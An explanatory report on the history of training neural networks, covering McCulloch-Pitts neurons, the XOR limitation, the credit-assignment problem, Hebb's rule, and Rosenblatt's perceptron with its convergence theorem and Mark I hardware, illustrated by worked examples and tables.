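# Early neural networks and the problem of training hidden layers, from McCulloch and Pitts to backpropagation

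## Threshold units, layers and the credit-assignment problem

An artificial neural network is a computing system of many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, that pass numbers to one another over weighted connections. The network learns when a procedure changes those weights in response to examples, so nobody has to write out the rule that leads from an input to the right answer. The idea dates from the 1940s. By 1960 two American groups, Frank Rosenblatt's at Cornell and Bernard Widrow's at Stanford, had machines that learned to sort simple patterns, but their learning rules adjusted only one layer of weights. Networks with more layers could compute much more, but for about 25 years researchers had no dependable way to train them. Backpropagation, the method most of the field eventually adopted, became widely known only in 1986. Explaining why the extra layers were so hard to train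 takes little mathematics, and most of it can be shown in networks small enough to check by hand.

### The threshold unit

The early networks consisted of threshold units. A threshold unit takes in several numbers, weighs them, adds them up, and then either fires (outputs 1) or stays silent (outputs 0). Anderson (1986), in *Learning and Problem Solving with Multilayer Connectionist Systems*, a doctoral thesis that reviews the early work, gives the rule in a form equivalent to this one:

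y = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b > 0, and y = 0 otherwise.

The x's are the inputs and y is the output. Each input has its own weight w, which is positive if that input should push the unit towards firing and negative if it should hold the unit back. The constant b is the bias, and everything to the left of the "greater than" sign is the weighted sum, including the bias. The bias is a convenient way to write a movable threshold. A unit that fires when the sum of its weighted inputs exceeds 1.5 is the same as one with a bias of −1.5 and a threshold of zero. Widrow and Lehr (1990), in *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks*, treat the bias as one more weight, attached to an input that is always 1, so a procedure that learns weights can also learn the threshold. Widrow's own units output −1 where others output 0, but this difference in notation does not change what a unit can compute.

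A threshold unit with weights of 1 and 1 and a bias of −1.5 computes the logical operation AND, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1. Raising the bias to −0.5 makes the same unit compute OR, which is 1 when at least one input is 1. The last column of the table shows a third operation, exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

| x₁ | x₂ | Weighted sum, b = −1.5 | Output (AND) | Weighted sum, b = −0.5 | Output (OR) | Wanted for XOR |
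|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

A person chose the weights here, but a learning rule has to find them from training examples. Each example pairs an input pattern with a target, the output the network should produce for that input. Each row of the table, together with one of the answer columns, is a training example.

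### Linear separability, and why one unit cannot compute XOR

The four possible input patterns of a two-input unit can be drawn as the corners of a square. The unit's output changes where the weighted sum is zero, along the straight line w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b = 0, where b is the bias. Widrow and Lehr give the line's slope as −w₁/w₂ and its intercept as −b/w₂. For the AND unit, the slope is −1 and the intercept is 1.5, so the line separates the corner (1, 1) from the other three. With three inputs the boundary is a plane, and with more it is a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent. A classification that such a boundary can make is called linearly separable, and a single threshold unit can compute all linearly separable classifications and no others.

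XOR is not among them. The two corners that should give 1 lie diagonally opposite each other, as do the two that should give 0, and no straight line puts one pair on one side and the other pair on the other. The algebra is just as short. As Widrow and Lehr point out, each pattern with its desired output amounts to an inequality that the weights must satisfy, and a set of inequalities can be inconsistent. For XOR there are four:

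- (0, 0) must give 0, so b ≤ 0.
- (1, 0) must give 1, so w₁ + b > 0.
- (0, 1) must give 1, so w₂ + b > 0.
- (1, 1) must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0.

Adding the second and third inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, but adding the first and fourth gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These contradict each other, so no weights and bias satisfy all four inequalities, and no learning rule can produce them, however long it runs.

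Of the sixteen possible logical functions of two inputs, Widrow and Lehr count fourteen that a single unit can realise. The exceptions are XOR and its negation. But with many inputs, only a small fraction of the possible functions is linearly separable. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved much more general limits of this kind.

### Hidden units and the counting of layers

A single threshold unit cannot compute XOR, but three units together can. XOR is true when OR is true and AND is not, so a third unit can compute it from the outputs of the two units in the table. The third unit has a weight of 1 on the OR unit, a weight of −1 on the AND unit, and a bias of −0.5. For the pattern (0, 1), its weighted sum is 1 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, so it fires. The sum is 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5 for (1, 1) and 0 − 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 for (0, 0), so the unit outputs 0 in both cases.

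The OR and AND units in this network are hidden units, meaning that their outputs are neither inputs to the network nor answers from it. Each training example for XOR pairs two input values with a target for the third unit, but doesn't specify what the hidden units should output. Barto and Anderson (1985), in *Structural Learning In Connectionist Systems*, describe the difficulty using a teacher who supplies errors. The teacher can correct the visible units, since their behaviour defines the network's answer, but can correct the hidden ones only by knowing beforehand how the network is to carry out the computation. Barto and Anderson observe that, with that knowledge, the task would be closer to programming than to learning.

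Writers count a network's layers in different ways. The XOR network has three layers if one counts units (inputs, hidden units and output), but two if one counts layers of weights. The textbook chapter *Multilayer Neural Networks* counts units, and notes in a footnote that some other authors call its "two-layer" networks single-layer. Rosenblatt also counted units, so his standard perceptron had three layers, although learning changed only one layer of weights. The rest of this report counts only trained layers, meaning layers of weights that learning changes, because this is the count that matters for the history of training. Rosenblatt's standard perceptron therefore has one layer, and an XOR network that learned all its weights would have two.

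### Gradient descent on a single weight

Gradient descent is a general way to find good weights when they cannot be calculated directly. The method is to measure the error in the output, calculate how that error responds to a small change in each weight, and change each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The size of each change is proportional to the response.

If a unit has one input, one weight, no bias and no threshold, its output is the input times the weight. With an input of 2 and a target of 4, the right weight is 2. If the weight starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is (4 − 2)² = 4. Raising the weight to 1.01 lowers the squared error to 3.9204. The error falls by about eight times the increase in the weight, so its slope at this point is close to −8. The exact slope, from calculus, is −2 × input × (target − output), or −2 × 2 × 2 = −8.

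The slope is negative, so the weight should rise. The size of the increase depends on a step size that the experimenter picks. With a step size of 0.05, the weight rises by 0.05 × 8 = 0.4, to 1.4, and the squared error falls from 4 to 1.44. At the new weight the slope is −4.8, so the next step is smaller, 0.24, and brings the weight to 1.64 and the error to about 0.52. The steps keep shrinking as the weight approaches 2. A step size of 0.25 would have been too large: the weight would jump from 1 to 3, overshooting 2 by as much as it had fallen short, then jump back to 1 and repeat the cycle forever.

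With many weights the procedure is the same, with one slope for each weight. Following the slopes downhill can end at a point that is only locally the best, a risk that Barto and Anderson raise for networks with hidden units. The example also deliberately left out the threshold. With a threshold, a small change in a weight usually leaves the output of 0 or 1 unchanged, so there is no slope to follow.

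### The credit-assignment problem

When a network with hidden units gives a wrong output, someone has to decide which internal weights to change. The same kind of problem also arises outside neural networks. Minsky, whom *Symbols versus Cybernetics* lists among the four main organizers of the Dartmouth meeting that marked out artificial intelligence as a field, named it the credit-assignment problem in "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence", a survey published in January 1961. His example was a game of chess or checkers. The program learns at the end whether it has won, but a vast number of internal decisions went into the result, and Minsky asked "how can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?" In practice, as the essay *Whose Fault Is it Anyway* remarks, blame has to be assigned as often as credit.

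Minsky considered dividing the credit equally, so that each of a million decisions would get a millionth of it. He thought this worked in special cases such as Rosenblatt's perceptron, where the connections strengthened by learning were sufficiently independent of one another, but that such machines could solve only correspondingly simple problems. Where decisions build on other decisions in a hierarchy, he expected running times to reach "fantastic" lengths.

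Minsky's cautionary example was a program by Richard Friedberg that tried to learn to write other programs, each 64 instructions long, for tasks as small as computing the AND of two bits. Whenever a program succeeded, the learning procedure made each of its instructions more likely to appear again in the same place. The machine solved some very simple tasks, but it took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Friedberg and his co-workers partly blamed the search steps, which were too small because they changed only one instruction at a time. Minsky thought the deeper problem was credit assignment, because the procedure rewarded instructions individually even though an instruction is useful only as part of a group that works together.

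Minsky also wrote that many people working on "random neural nets" did not seem to feel the urgency of the problem. In the preface to his book on perceptrons, Rosenblatt (1962) recommended the survey as an entertaining statement of the views of "the loyal opposition".

Minsky's discussion combines two problems that later writers separated. Anderson takes their names, temporal and structural credit assignment, from his colleague Sutton's *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984), and adds that Waterman had drawn the distinction in 1970. The temporal problem is to decide which of many successive moves were responsible for the result. A chess player who loses on move 40 may have made the decisive mistake on move 12. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which Minsky admired, avoided much of this problem by learning after each move from the difference between its direct evaluation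 of the position and the evaluation it reached by looking several moves ahead.

The structural problem remains even when the move responsible for the outcome is known. Many parts of the player contributed to that move, and the credit or blame has to go to the right ones. Tavakoli, in *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning*, defines the problem in much the same way, as distributing credit for an action's outcome among the component structures or internal decisions that produced the action. Current usage can obscure this structural problem. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) use "credit assignment problem" for only the temporal problem, the difficulty of linking actions to their long-term consequences.

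Hidden layers pose the structural problem of how to divide the error among the weights inside the network. When every training example comes with a target, each answer can be checked at once, so there is no sequence of moves to untangle. Suppose the XOR network's AND unit has a bias of −2.5 instead of −1.5, so that it never fires. The network still gets three of the four patterns right, but for (1, 1) it outputs 1 where the target is 0. Lowering the output unit's bias until it never fires would correct this error but spoil the answers for (0, 1) and (1, 0). Stopping the OR unit from firing on (1, 1) would also correct it, but the OR unit is a single threshold unit, and by the proof above it cannot do that and still give the right answers on the other three patterns. Raising the AND unit's bias corrects the error without spoiling any other answer. All three changes produce the target for (1,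 1), so that example alone gives no reason to prefer the third.

In larger networks the parts interfere with each other during learning as well. Anderson notes that a change in one layer can strengthen, weaken, cancel or reverse the effect of a change in another, and he blames the difficulty of the structural problem for the slow development of multilayer learning systems. As evidence he cites a 1977 review by Smith and colleagues, in which he found only two learning systems with more than one learning layer, both from around 1960.

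Teaching chronologies tend to skip the years between Rosenblatt's perceptron in 1958 and backpropagation in 1986, as the one in Minneker (2026), in *Neural Networks*, does. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a model of the nerve cell as a threshold unit, without a rule for learning. Between 1958 and 1960 Rosenblatt, and then Widrow with his student Ted Hoff, introduced machines that learned one layer of weights from examples. In 1969 Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such machines cannot compute. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how to assign credit to hidden units by replacing the threshold with a smooth function. As LibreTexts' *Empiricism and Internal Representations* explains, this let calculus relate the overall error to a single connection deep inside the network. Paul Werbos and David Parker had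 each found the method earlier, Werbos as early as 1971 by Widrow and Lehr's account, but few people had noticed.

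## The McCulloch-Pitts neuron

Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist and psychiatrist, wanted to explain thought in terms of nerve cells. Walter Pitts, who did most of the difficult mathematics in their joint work, had left home at 15 and studied logic and biophysics at the University of Chicago without enrolling. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, described networks of idealised neurons in symbolic logic. Piccinini (2004), in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*, points out that a group of biophysicists around Nicolas Rashevsky in Chicago, which Pitts had joined, was already doing mathematical work on such networks, although many writers treat the 1943 paper as the start of neural network research. Rashevsky's group described nerve activity by the frequency of impulses and used differential equations, which are suited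 to continuous quantities. McCulloch and Pitts instead followed each impulse separately, which allowed them to use logic.

### Five assumptions

McCulloch and Pitts based their theory on five assumptions about neurons and synapses, the junctions where one neuron acts on another:

1. A neuron either fires or does not fire.
2. A neuron fires only if a certain fixed number of its synapses are excited at almost the same moment. This number does not depend on where the synapses lie or on what the neuron did before.
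3. The only delay that matters is the delay at the synapse.
4. A single active inhibitory synapse prevents the neuron from firing at that moment.
5. The structure of the network does not change.

The third assumption is that time passes in equal steps, each one synaptic delay long, and that all neurons update together. Kleene (1951), in *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata*, summarizes the resulting model in one rule. A neuron fires at time t if at least h excitatory endings on it, and no inhibitory ones, come from neurons that fired at time t − 1, where h is the neuron's threshold.

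McCulloch and Pitts knew that real neurons are less regular than the ones in their model. Their introduction describes how a neuron's excitability rises and falls after each impulse, and McCulloch later said that they had made their formal neurons "deliberately as impoverished as possible".

The 1943 neuron has no adjustable weights, although later accounts often credit McCulloch and Pitts with the weighted threshold unit. In a passage quoted by Piccinini, for example, Koch and Segev (2000) described the units as computing with "the appropriate synaptic weights". One neuron may have several synapses on another, which works like a positive whole-number weight, but the builder of the network fixes their number. An active inhibitory input prevents the neuron from firing however much excitation it receives, unlike a negative weight, which enough excitation can outweigh.

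One of the paper's diagrams illustrates the difference between the two kinds of inhibition. Neurons 2 and 3 excite neuron 4, and either can fire it alone. Neuron 1 inhibits neuron 4 by raising its threshold, so that neurons 2 and 3 must then fire together. A single weighted unit can do this with weights of −1, 1 and 1 and a bias of −0.5. If an inhibitory input instead prevents firing outright, the same behaviour requires three neurons: one fires when 2 or 3 fires and 1 is silent, another fires when 1, 2 and 3 all fire, and the last fires if either of these does. The output then comes one time step later. McCulloch and Pitts proved that, apart from such delays, networks with one kind of inhibition can reproduce the behaviour of networks with the other. The choice therefore did not affect what their networks could compute, and experiments had not yet settled which kind real neurons used.

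### Firing as a true proposition

All-or-none firing mattered to McCulloch and Pitts because it matched classical logic, in which a proposition is either true or false. They wrote N₁(t) for the statement that neuron 1 fires at time t. If neuron 3 fires exactly when neurons 1 and 2 both fired one step earlier, then N₃(t) is equivalent to N₁(t − 1) AND N₂(t − 1). The network's wiring thus corresponds to a logical formula. A neuron that could fire at 0.7 of full strength could not be translated this way, because classical logic has no partly true propositions.

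McCulloch had been looking for such a correspondence since the 1920s, when he imagined "psychons", the smallest possible mental events, each of which either happened or did not and implied something about its cause. In 1929 it occurred to him that nerve impulses might be these events. The 1943 paper therefore treats impulses as having meaning, as well as being describable by logic. Piccinini finds this step dubious, because a formula that describes when a neuron fires does not show that the firing is a thought with that content. The paper's method of building networks does not depend on its theory of mind.

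That method uses four small networks. One repeats a neuron's signal a step later, and the others compute OR, AND, and AND NOT (the first neuron fired and the second did not). In the diagrams, a neuron needs impulses through two excitatory synapses to fire, in keeping with McCulloch and Pitts's remark that nobody had seen an impulse through a single synapse fire a neuron. For AND, each input neuron has one synapse on the output neuron, so both must fire. For OR, each has two, so either input can fire the output neuron alone.

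### A network for the illusion of heat

McCulloch and Pitts demonstrated the method on an illusion. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment and is then removed produces a feeling of heat, whereas longer contact produces only a feeling of cold. They assumed one receptor for heat and one for cold, and two further neurons whose firing stands for the sensations. Writing H and C for the firing of the heat and cold receptors, they required that:

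- the heat-sensation neuron fires at time t if H(t − 1) OR [C(t − 3) AND NOT C(t − 2)];
- the cold-sensation neuron fires at time t if C(t − 2) AND C(t − 1).

The construction starts from the innermost part of the formulas and works outwards. The cold receptor excites neuron a, which repeats the receptor's signal one time step later. Neuron a and the receptor together excite the cold-sensation neuron through an AND connection, so it fires only after two cold signals in a row. Neuron a also excites neuron b, which the receptor inhibits, so b fires only when a cold signal has just stopped. The heat receptor and neuron b excite the heat-sensation neuron through an OR connection.

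The table follows a brief touch, during which the cold receptor fires only at time 0.

| Time | Cold receptor | Neuron a | Neuron b | Heat sensation | Cold sensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the receptor keeps firing, it inhibits neuron b at every step, and the cold-sensation neuron fires from time 2 onwards. The network fails to match the illusion when a long contact ends, because neuron b fires once and the heat-sensation neuron fires one step later, although the person should feel only cold. An additional neuron could prevent this by repeating a's signal one step later and inhibiting b, so that b would fire only after a single isolated cold signal.

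McCulloch and Pitts noted that different networks could produce the same illusion, and they did not present theirs as the real mechanism. In a trained network, a and b would be called hidden units. McCulloch and Pitts took the functions of these units from the formula, which they had written in full before drawing any connections.

### What they proved for networks without loops

McCulloch and Pitts proved that a logical formula can describe each neuron in a network without loops, and that such a network can implement any formula built from delays, OR, AND, and AND NOT. The formula for a neuron is first written in terms of the neurons that feed it, then expanded by repeated substitution until only the network's inputs remain. A network for a given formula is built by joining the small networks that compute the four operations.

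McCulloch and Pitts also identified which logical combinations of past inputs a network can compute. The combination must be false when all its parts are false, because a network cannot fire when nothing has excited it. NOT by itself fails this condition, but XOR meets it, even though no single unit can compute XOR. Their 1943 result therefore implied that hidden units extend what a network can compute. How a network could acquire the right connections without a designer remained an open question.

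Kleene's version of the proof shows how many neurons this general construction can require. Two input neurons observed over three time steps can produce 2⁶ = 64 different firing patterns. A network can detect any set of these patterns that excludes the one with no firing, using one neuron for each pattern in the set and an OR neuron to combine their outputs. It gives its answer within two steps of the last input. One of Kleene's example sets has 40 patterns, so this method requires 40 pattern neurons, but a short formula describes the same set and leads to a much smaller network.

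The construction method had its clearest success in computer design, where John von Neumann used it in 1945 to describe the logic circuits of a digital computer. According to Piccinini, neurophysiologists largely ignored the theory. Builders of learning machines kept its on-off units and discovered the drawback only when they tried to train hidden layers.

### Loops, Turing machines and Kleene's correction

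A loop gives a network memory. If a neuron excites itself strongly enough, one impulse from outside will start it firing indefinitely. Its activity then shows that the impulse arrived at some time in the past, but not when. Formulas for such networks need phrases like "at some earlier time", and McCulloch and Pitts found their theory much harder than that of networks without loops. They admitted that lack of space had made their presentation sketchy, and Piccinini reports that it also contains errors.

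McCulloch and Pitts compared their networks with Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on an unlimited tape and that mathematicians use to define what can be computed. They stated that a network with a tape, and the means to read and write on it, could compute exactly what a Turing machine can. Without the tape, a network with loops could compute only some of those things. They called this "easily shown" and gave no proof.

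Many later writers have wrongly credited McCulloch and Pitts with proving that their networks can compute anything a Turing machine can. Piccinini traces the mistake partly to McCulloch, who wrote in a 1948 letter that such networks "can compute any computable number". But a network of n neurons has at most 2ⁿ states of firing and silence, so it can distinguish only a limited number of input histories. For example, it can register whether an input has fired an odd number of times, but not whether two inputs have fired equally often, because the difference between the two counts may grow without limit.

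In work he began in 1951 and published in 1956, the mathematician Stephen Kleene determined which histories of input the networks can detect. A network detects a history if a particular neuron fires when that history has occurred. Kleene found McCulloch and Pitts's treatment of loops obscure and, as Piccinini recounts, had also found an apparent counterexample to it, so he started afresh. He showed that the networks can detect only the "regular events", which are built from finite firing patterns by allowing alternatives, placing one pattern after another, and repeating a pattern any number of times. He also showed that the same limit holds for all finite automata, which are machines with a fixed, finite number of internal states. Rabin and Scott, in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, count the nerve nets of McCulloch and Pitts among the first definitions of such a machine.

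### Why replacing changeable synapses with loops is not learning

The assumption of a fixed structure seems to exclude learning, which McCulloch and Pitts took to involve permanent changes in the network. They proved that loops can replace changeable synapses. They imagined a synapse that at first has no effect. If its incoming fibre is ever active when the receiving neuron fires, the synapse permanently becomes an ordinary excitatory one.

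Suppose that food always makes an animal salivate, but a bell does so only after the two have occurred together. In a network with fixed connections, one neuron can detect when the bell and food first coincide and start a loop of neurons that keeps firing forever. Another neuron fires when the loop and the bell are both active, and triggers salivation. The animal seems to have acquired a new connection, although all its connections existed from the start.

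This proves that the logical description still applies to a network whose synapses change. The construction is not a procedure for learning, because the designer must provide a detector and a loop in advance for every change that might be needed. Nothing in it compares the network's output with a correct answer or selects which synapses to change to improve that output. McCulloch and Pitts did not offer the loops as an explanation of real learning. They regarded learning as a change that can survive sleep, anaesthesia, convulsions and coma, whereas a loop loses its record if its activity stops.

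### Hebb's rule

In his book *The Organization of Behavior* (1949), the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb gave the first influential account of how connections between neurons change. The Canadian Association for Neuroscience's *Donald Olding Hebb* quotes the book's best-known passage, in which Hebb proposed that a cell A that repeatedly helps to fire a cell B becomes more effective at firing it, through growth or a metabolic change in one or both cells. In a sentence quoted in *Hebbian theory* on Kris Yotam's wiki, he also assumed that circulating activity tends to cause lasting changes in the cells if it persists or recurs. A loop could thus hold a memory briefly while a more durable one formed. Brown (2020), in *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior*, suggests that Hebb's most important idea may have been the cell assembly, a group of cells that such changes bind together, although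 scientists cite the strengthened synapse more often.

Hebb's condition resembles the one McCulloch and Pitts had set for their changeable synapse, since both depend on joint activity. Hebb, however, meant it as a hypothesis about real brains, and expected the change to build up with repetition. His statement gives no formula. Later writers often express it as

change in weight = step size × activity of A × activity of B,

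but Hebb did not specify the size of the change, a limit to the growth, or a way for connections to weaken. With this formula and units that output 0 or 1, weights can only rise.

The rule also does not use the correct answer. Suppose a threshold unit should compute AND but has weights of 0.6 and 0.6 and a bias of −0.5. For the input (0, 1), its weighted sum is 0.1, so it fires when it should stay silent. With a step size of 0.1, the formula raises the second weight to 0.7 and the sum to 0.2, which reinforces the error. If a unit stays silent when it should fire, its activity is 0, so its weights do not change. The rule can be applied to hidden units without targets because it needs only the activity of the two connected cells, but the resulting changes are as likely to strengthen a mistake as a correct response.

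## Rosenblatt's perceptron and its learning rule

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, wanted an exact theory of brain networks that included learning. In *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958), he named Hebb as an inspiration but objected that Hebb had never produced a model that could predict behaviour from the properties of nerve cells. He also thought symbolic logic was the wrong tool, because describing a network with a logical formula requires knowing every connection. Rosenblatt assumed that the brain's most important networks are largely random at birth and differ between individuals. He therefore turned to probability theory and asked what a randomly wired network would be likely to learn.

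### Sensory, association and response units

A perceptron has three kinds of unit. The sensory units form an artificial retina, and in the simplest models each one is on if enough light falls on it and off otherwise. The association units are threshold units, each with excitatory and inhibitory connections from randomly chosen sensory units across the retina. The response units add up the signals from the association units and give the answer, such as 1 for a square and 0 for a circle.

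Learning changes only the strength of the signals that reach the response units. The random connections between the retina and the association units stay fixed. Rosenblatt's 1962 book, *Principles of Neurodynamics*, includes these fixed connections and a single response unit in its definition of a "simple perceptron". The association units are hidden units, so the perceptron had an untrained hidden layer from the beginning.

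Rosenblatt relied on having many random association units instead of training them. With enough of them, some will happen to respond to useful combinations of points. For instance, if one computes OR and another computes AND, the response unit can learn XOR from their outputs. If no association unit computes anything useful, training the response unit cannot make up for it.

A perceptron can apply what it learns about one picture to another if both activate many of the same association units. For example, an association unit might have ten excitatory connections, no inhibitory ones and a threshold that requires all ten connected points to be lit. If this unit fires for one picture, and a second picture lights 80% of the points that the first one lit, each of the unit's ten points has a probability of 0.8 of being lit again. The unit therefore fires again with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11.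 If the second picture lights only half of those points, the probability falls to about 0.001.

Rosenblatt used such probabilities to derive a condition for recognising pictures the perceptron has never seen. An association unit that fires for one square must be more likely than the average unit to fire for another square, and less likely than average to fire for a circle. If the condition holds, accuracy on new squares and circles eventually equals accuracy on the training pictures, and adding association units brings both as close to 100% as desired. If the experimenter instead assigns random patterns of dots to the two responses, the perceptron can memorise some of them but has no basis for classifying new ones.

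### The reinforcement schemes of 1958

The perceptron of 1958 did not yet use the learning rule that now bears its name. Each association unit had a "value", which set the strength of its output, and Rosenblatt compared several ways of changing it:

- In the alpha system, a unit gains a fixed amount of value whenever it is active, and keeps it.
- In the beta system, all the units connected to one response share a constant rate of gain, which goes to the active ones.
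- In the gamma system, active units gain at the expense of inactive ones connected to the same response, so the total stays constant.

In a typical experiment, the experimenter showed the perceptron a picture and forced it to give the desired response. The active association units connected to that response gained value. This resembles the formula for Hebb's rule, except that the experimenter sets the activity of the output unit. The correct answer therefore influences learning, but the values change by the same amount whether or not the perceptron would have answered correctly by itself.

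Rosenblatt also described "bivalent" systems, in which active units can lose value as well as gain it. These systems could learn by trial and error, with reward for a correct response and punishment for a wrong one. He noted that they were less prone than the other systems to favor a wrong response when the pictures associated with it were larger or more frequent.

The AND problem shows how much the frequency of examples can matter. Suppose each presentation changes the bias and the weights of the active inputs by +1 if the target is 1 and by −1 if it is 0, regardless of the unit's output. After one presentation of each of the four patterns, starting from zero, both weights are 0 and the bias is −2, so the unit never fires. Further rounds only lower the bias. If (1, 1) appears three times per round, so that both classes appear equally often, both weights become 2 and the bias 0, and the unit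 wrongly fires for (0, 1) and (1, 0). Showing (1, 1) exactly twice per round works, but the experimenter would have to know that in advance.

### The error-correcting rule

In February 1960 Rosenblatt issued a laboratory report on a different procedure, which changes the weights only after a mistake. Hay, Lynch and Smith (1960), in *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual*, explain that the machine first responds by itself and that the operator then corrects only the wrong responses. They add that this generally leads to better learning than forcing the responses. With outputs of 0 and 1, the rule for each weight is

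change in weight = step size × (target − output) × input,

and the bias changes by step size × (target − output). If the answer is right, the difference is zero and nothing changes. If the unit stays silent when it should fire, the weights of all active inputs rise. If it fires when it should stay silent, they fall. The inputs in this formula are the outputs of the association units, since the rule applies only to the last layer.

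The table shows the rule training a unit to compute AND with a step size of 1. The weights and the bias start at zero, and the patterns repeat in the order (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1). The table includes only the presentations that led to a correction. As before, the unit fires only if its weighted sum is greater than zero.

| Correction | Round | Pattern | Weighted sum | Output | Target | New weights | New bias |
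|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 2 | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2, 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2, 0 | −1 |
| 6 | 3 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | −2 |
| 7 | 3 | (1, 1) | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2, 1 | −1 |
| 8 | 4 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | −2 |
| 9 | 4 | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2, 2 | −1 |
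| 10 | 5 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2, 1 | −2 |

In the sixth round the unit classifies all four patterns correctly, so learning stops with weights of 2 and 1 and a bias of −2. The number of mistakes per round goes from one to three, three, two, one and finally zero. The first correction makes the unit fire for every pattern, and the third and fourth rounds each undo part of the previous round's progress. It is not obvious from the rule that these reversals must end.

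### The convergence theorem

The perceptron convergence theorem states that if some set of weights classifies all the training examples correctly, the learning rule finds such a set after a finite number of corrections. This holds for any starting weights and any order of examples, as long as each example keeps coming back.

In *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons* (1963), a report based on an April 1962 talk, Novikoff called the theorem "one of the most often re-proved results in the field". He said its first statements were unclear enough to make reasonable people doubt that it was true. The short proof below is usually credited to him and to Rosenblatt's collaborator H. D. Block, who published in 1962.

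The proof is shorter if the inputs of an example, followed by a 1 for the bias, are written as a single vector x, and the weights, followed by the bias, as a vector w. The weighted sum is then the dot product w·x, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Let z be x if the target is 1 and −x if the target is 0. For either target, a mistake then means that w·z is zero or negative, and the correction with a step size of 1 adds z to w.

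Let u be a solution, which exists by assumption, scaled to length 1. Let γ, the margin, be the smallest value of u·z over all the examples, and assume it is greater than zero. Let R be the length of the longest example vector. Suppose the weights start at zero and have been corrected k times.

1. Each correction adds some z to w, so it raises u·w by at least γ. After k corrections, u·w is at least kγ. The length of w cannot be smaller than its dot product with a vector of length 1, so |w| ≥ kγ.
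2. Each correction changes the squared length of w from |w|² to |w|² + 2w·z + |z|². The middle term is zero or negative, because the unit has just made a mistake on this example. The squared length therefore grows by at most R² each time, and |w|² ≤ kR².
3. Together these give k²γ² ≤ |w|² ≤ kR², and dividing by kγ² gives **k ≤ R²/γ²**.

If the weights keep moving towards a solution, they must grow at least in proportion to the number of mistakes, but they can grow only roughly as the square root of that number. Novikoff allowed any starting weights and ended his proof by noting that these two inequalities must conflict after enough mistakes. If the weights start at zero, the inequalities give the explicit limit above.

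For AND, the longest example vector is (1, 1, 1), so R² is 3. The solution with the largest margin has weights of 2 and 2 and a bias of −3. Its smallest value of w·z is 1 and its squared length is 17, so γ² is 1/17 and the limit is 3 × 17 = 51 mistakes. The run in the table made ten. The number of examples does not appear in the formula, but a small margin can make the limit very large. The theorem covers only the training examples and does not guarantee correct answers on new ones.

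After finishing his work, Novikoff learned that the mathematician Shmuel Agmon had studied similar correction procedures for systems of inequalities in 1954. Agmon's procedures differed in detail, but training examples also impose a system of inequalities on the weights.

### What happens when no solution exists

If the classes are not linearly separable, there is no vector u and the proof does not apply. The rule then never stops, because every set of weights gets at least one example wrong and so leads to another correction. On XOR, starting from zero and taking the patterns in the same order as before, the rule reaches weights of −1 and 0 and a bias of 1 after the second round. In the third round the unit gets each of the four patterns wrong in turn, and the four corrections cancel out, so every later round repeats the third.

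With these weights the unit classifies two of the four patterns correctly, although a unit that computes OR would get three right. The error-correcting rule therefore does not settle on the weights that make the fewest errors. An observer also cannot tell from a long run of mistakes whether the problem has no solution or has one with only a small margin.

Whether a perceptron can separate two classes of pictures depends on the outputs of its association units, not directly on the pictures. Two classes that no single threshold unit could separate using the retina's signals may become separable after those signals pass through the random hidden layer. If the classes are still not separable, the only remedy in a simple perceptron is to wire the association units differently or add more of them.

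### The Mark I

Rosenblatt's group first simulated perceptrons on an IBM 704 computer and then built one, the Mark I. Rosenblatt credits the engineering mainly to Charles Wightman and Francis Martin and the experiments to John Hay. Hay and colleagues describe the machine in detail. Its retina had 400 photocells in a 20 × 20 grid, mounted where the film would sit in a camera. The machine had 512 association units and eight response units behind the retina.

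Each association unit had a small electric motor that turned a potentiometer, a variable resistor whose position set the unit's output between −11 and +11 volts. The positions of these 512 potentiometers were the machine's entire memory. At full voltage a motor turned its potentiometer only about a sixteenth of a revolution per minute, but a response unit could react to a difference of a few thousandths of a volt, so small movements could change an answer.

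The fixed layer consisted of wires on a plugboard. A program on the IBM 704 chose the connections with random numbers and printed them out, one association unit to a page. People then plugged in the wires by hand. With all 512 association units in use, each could have up to 15 excitatory and 15 inhibitory connections. Changing them was slow and wore out the sockets, and the manual advises against doing it often. Training the hidden layer would therefore not have been feasible on this machine, even if there had been a rule for it.

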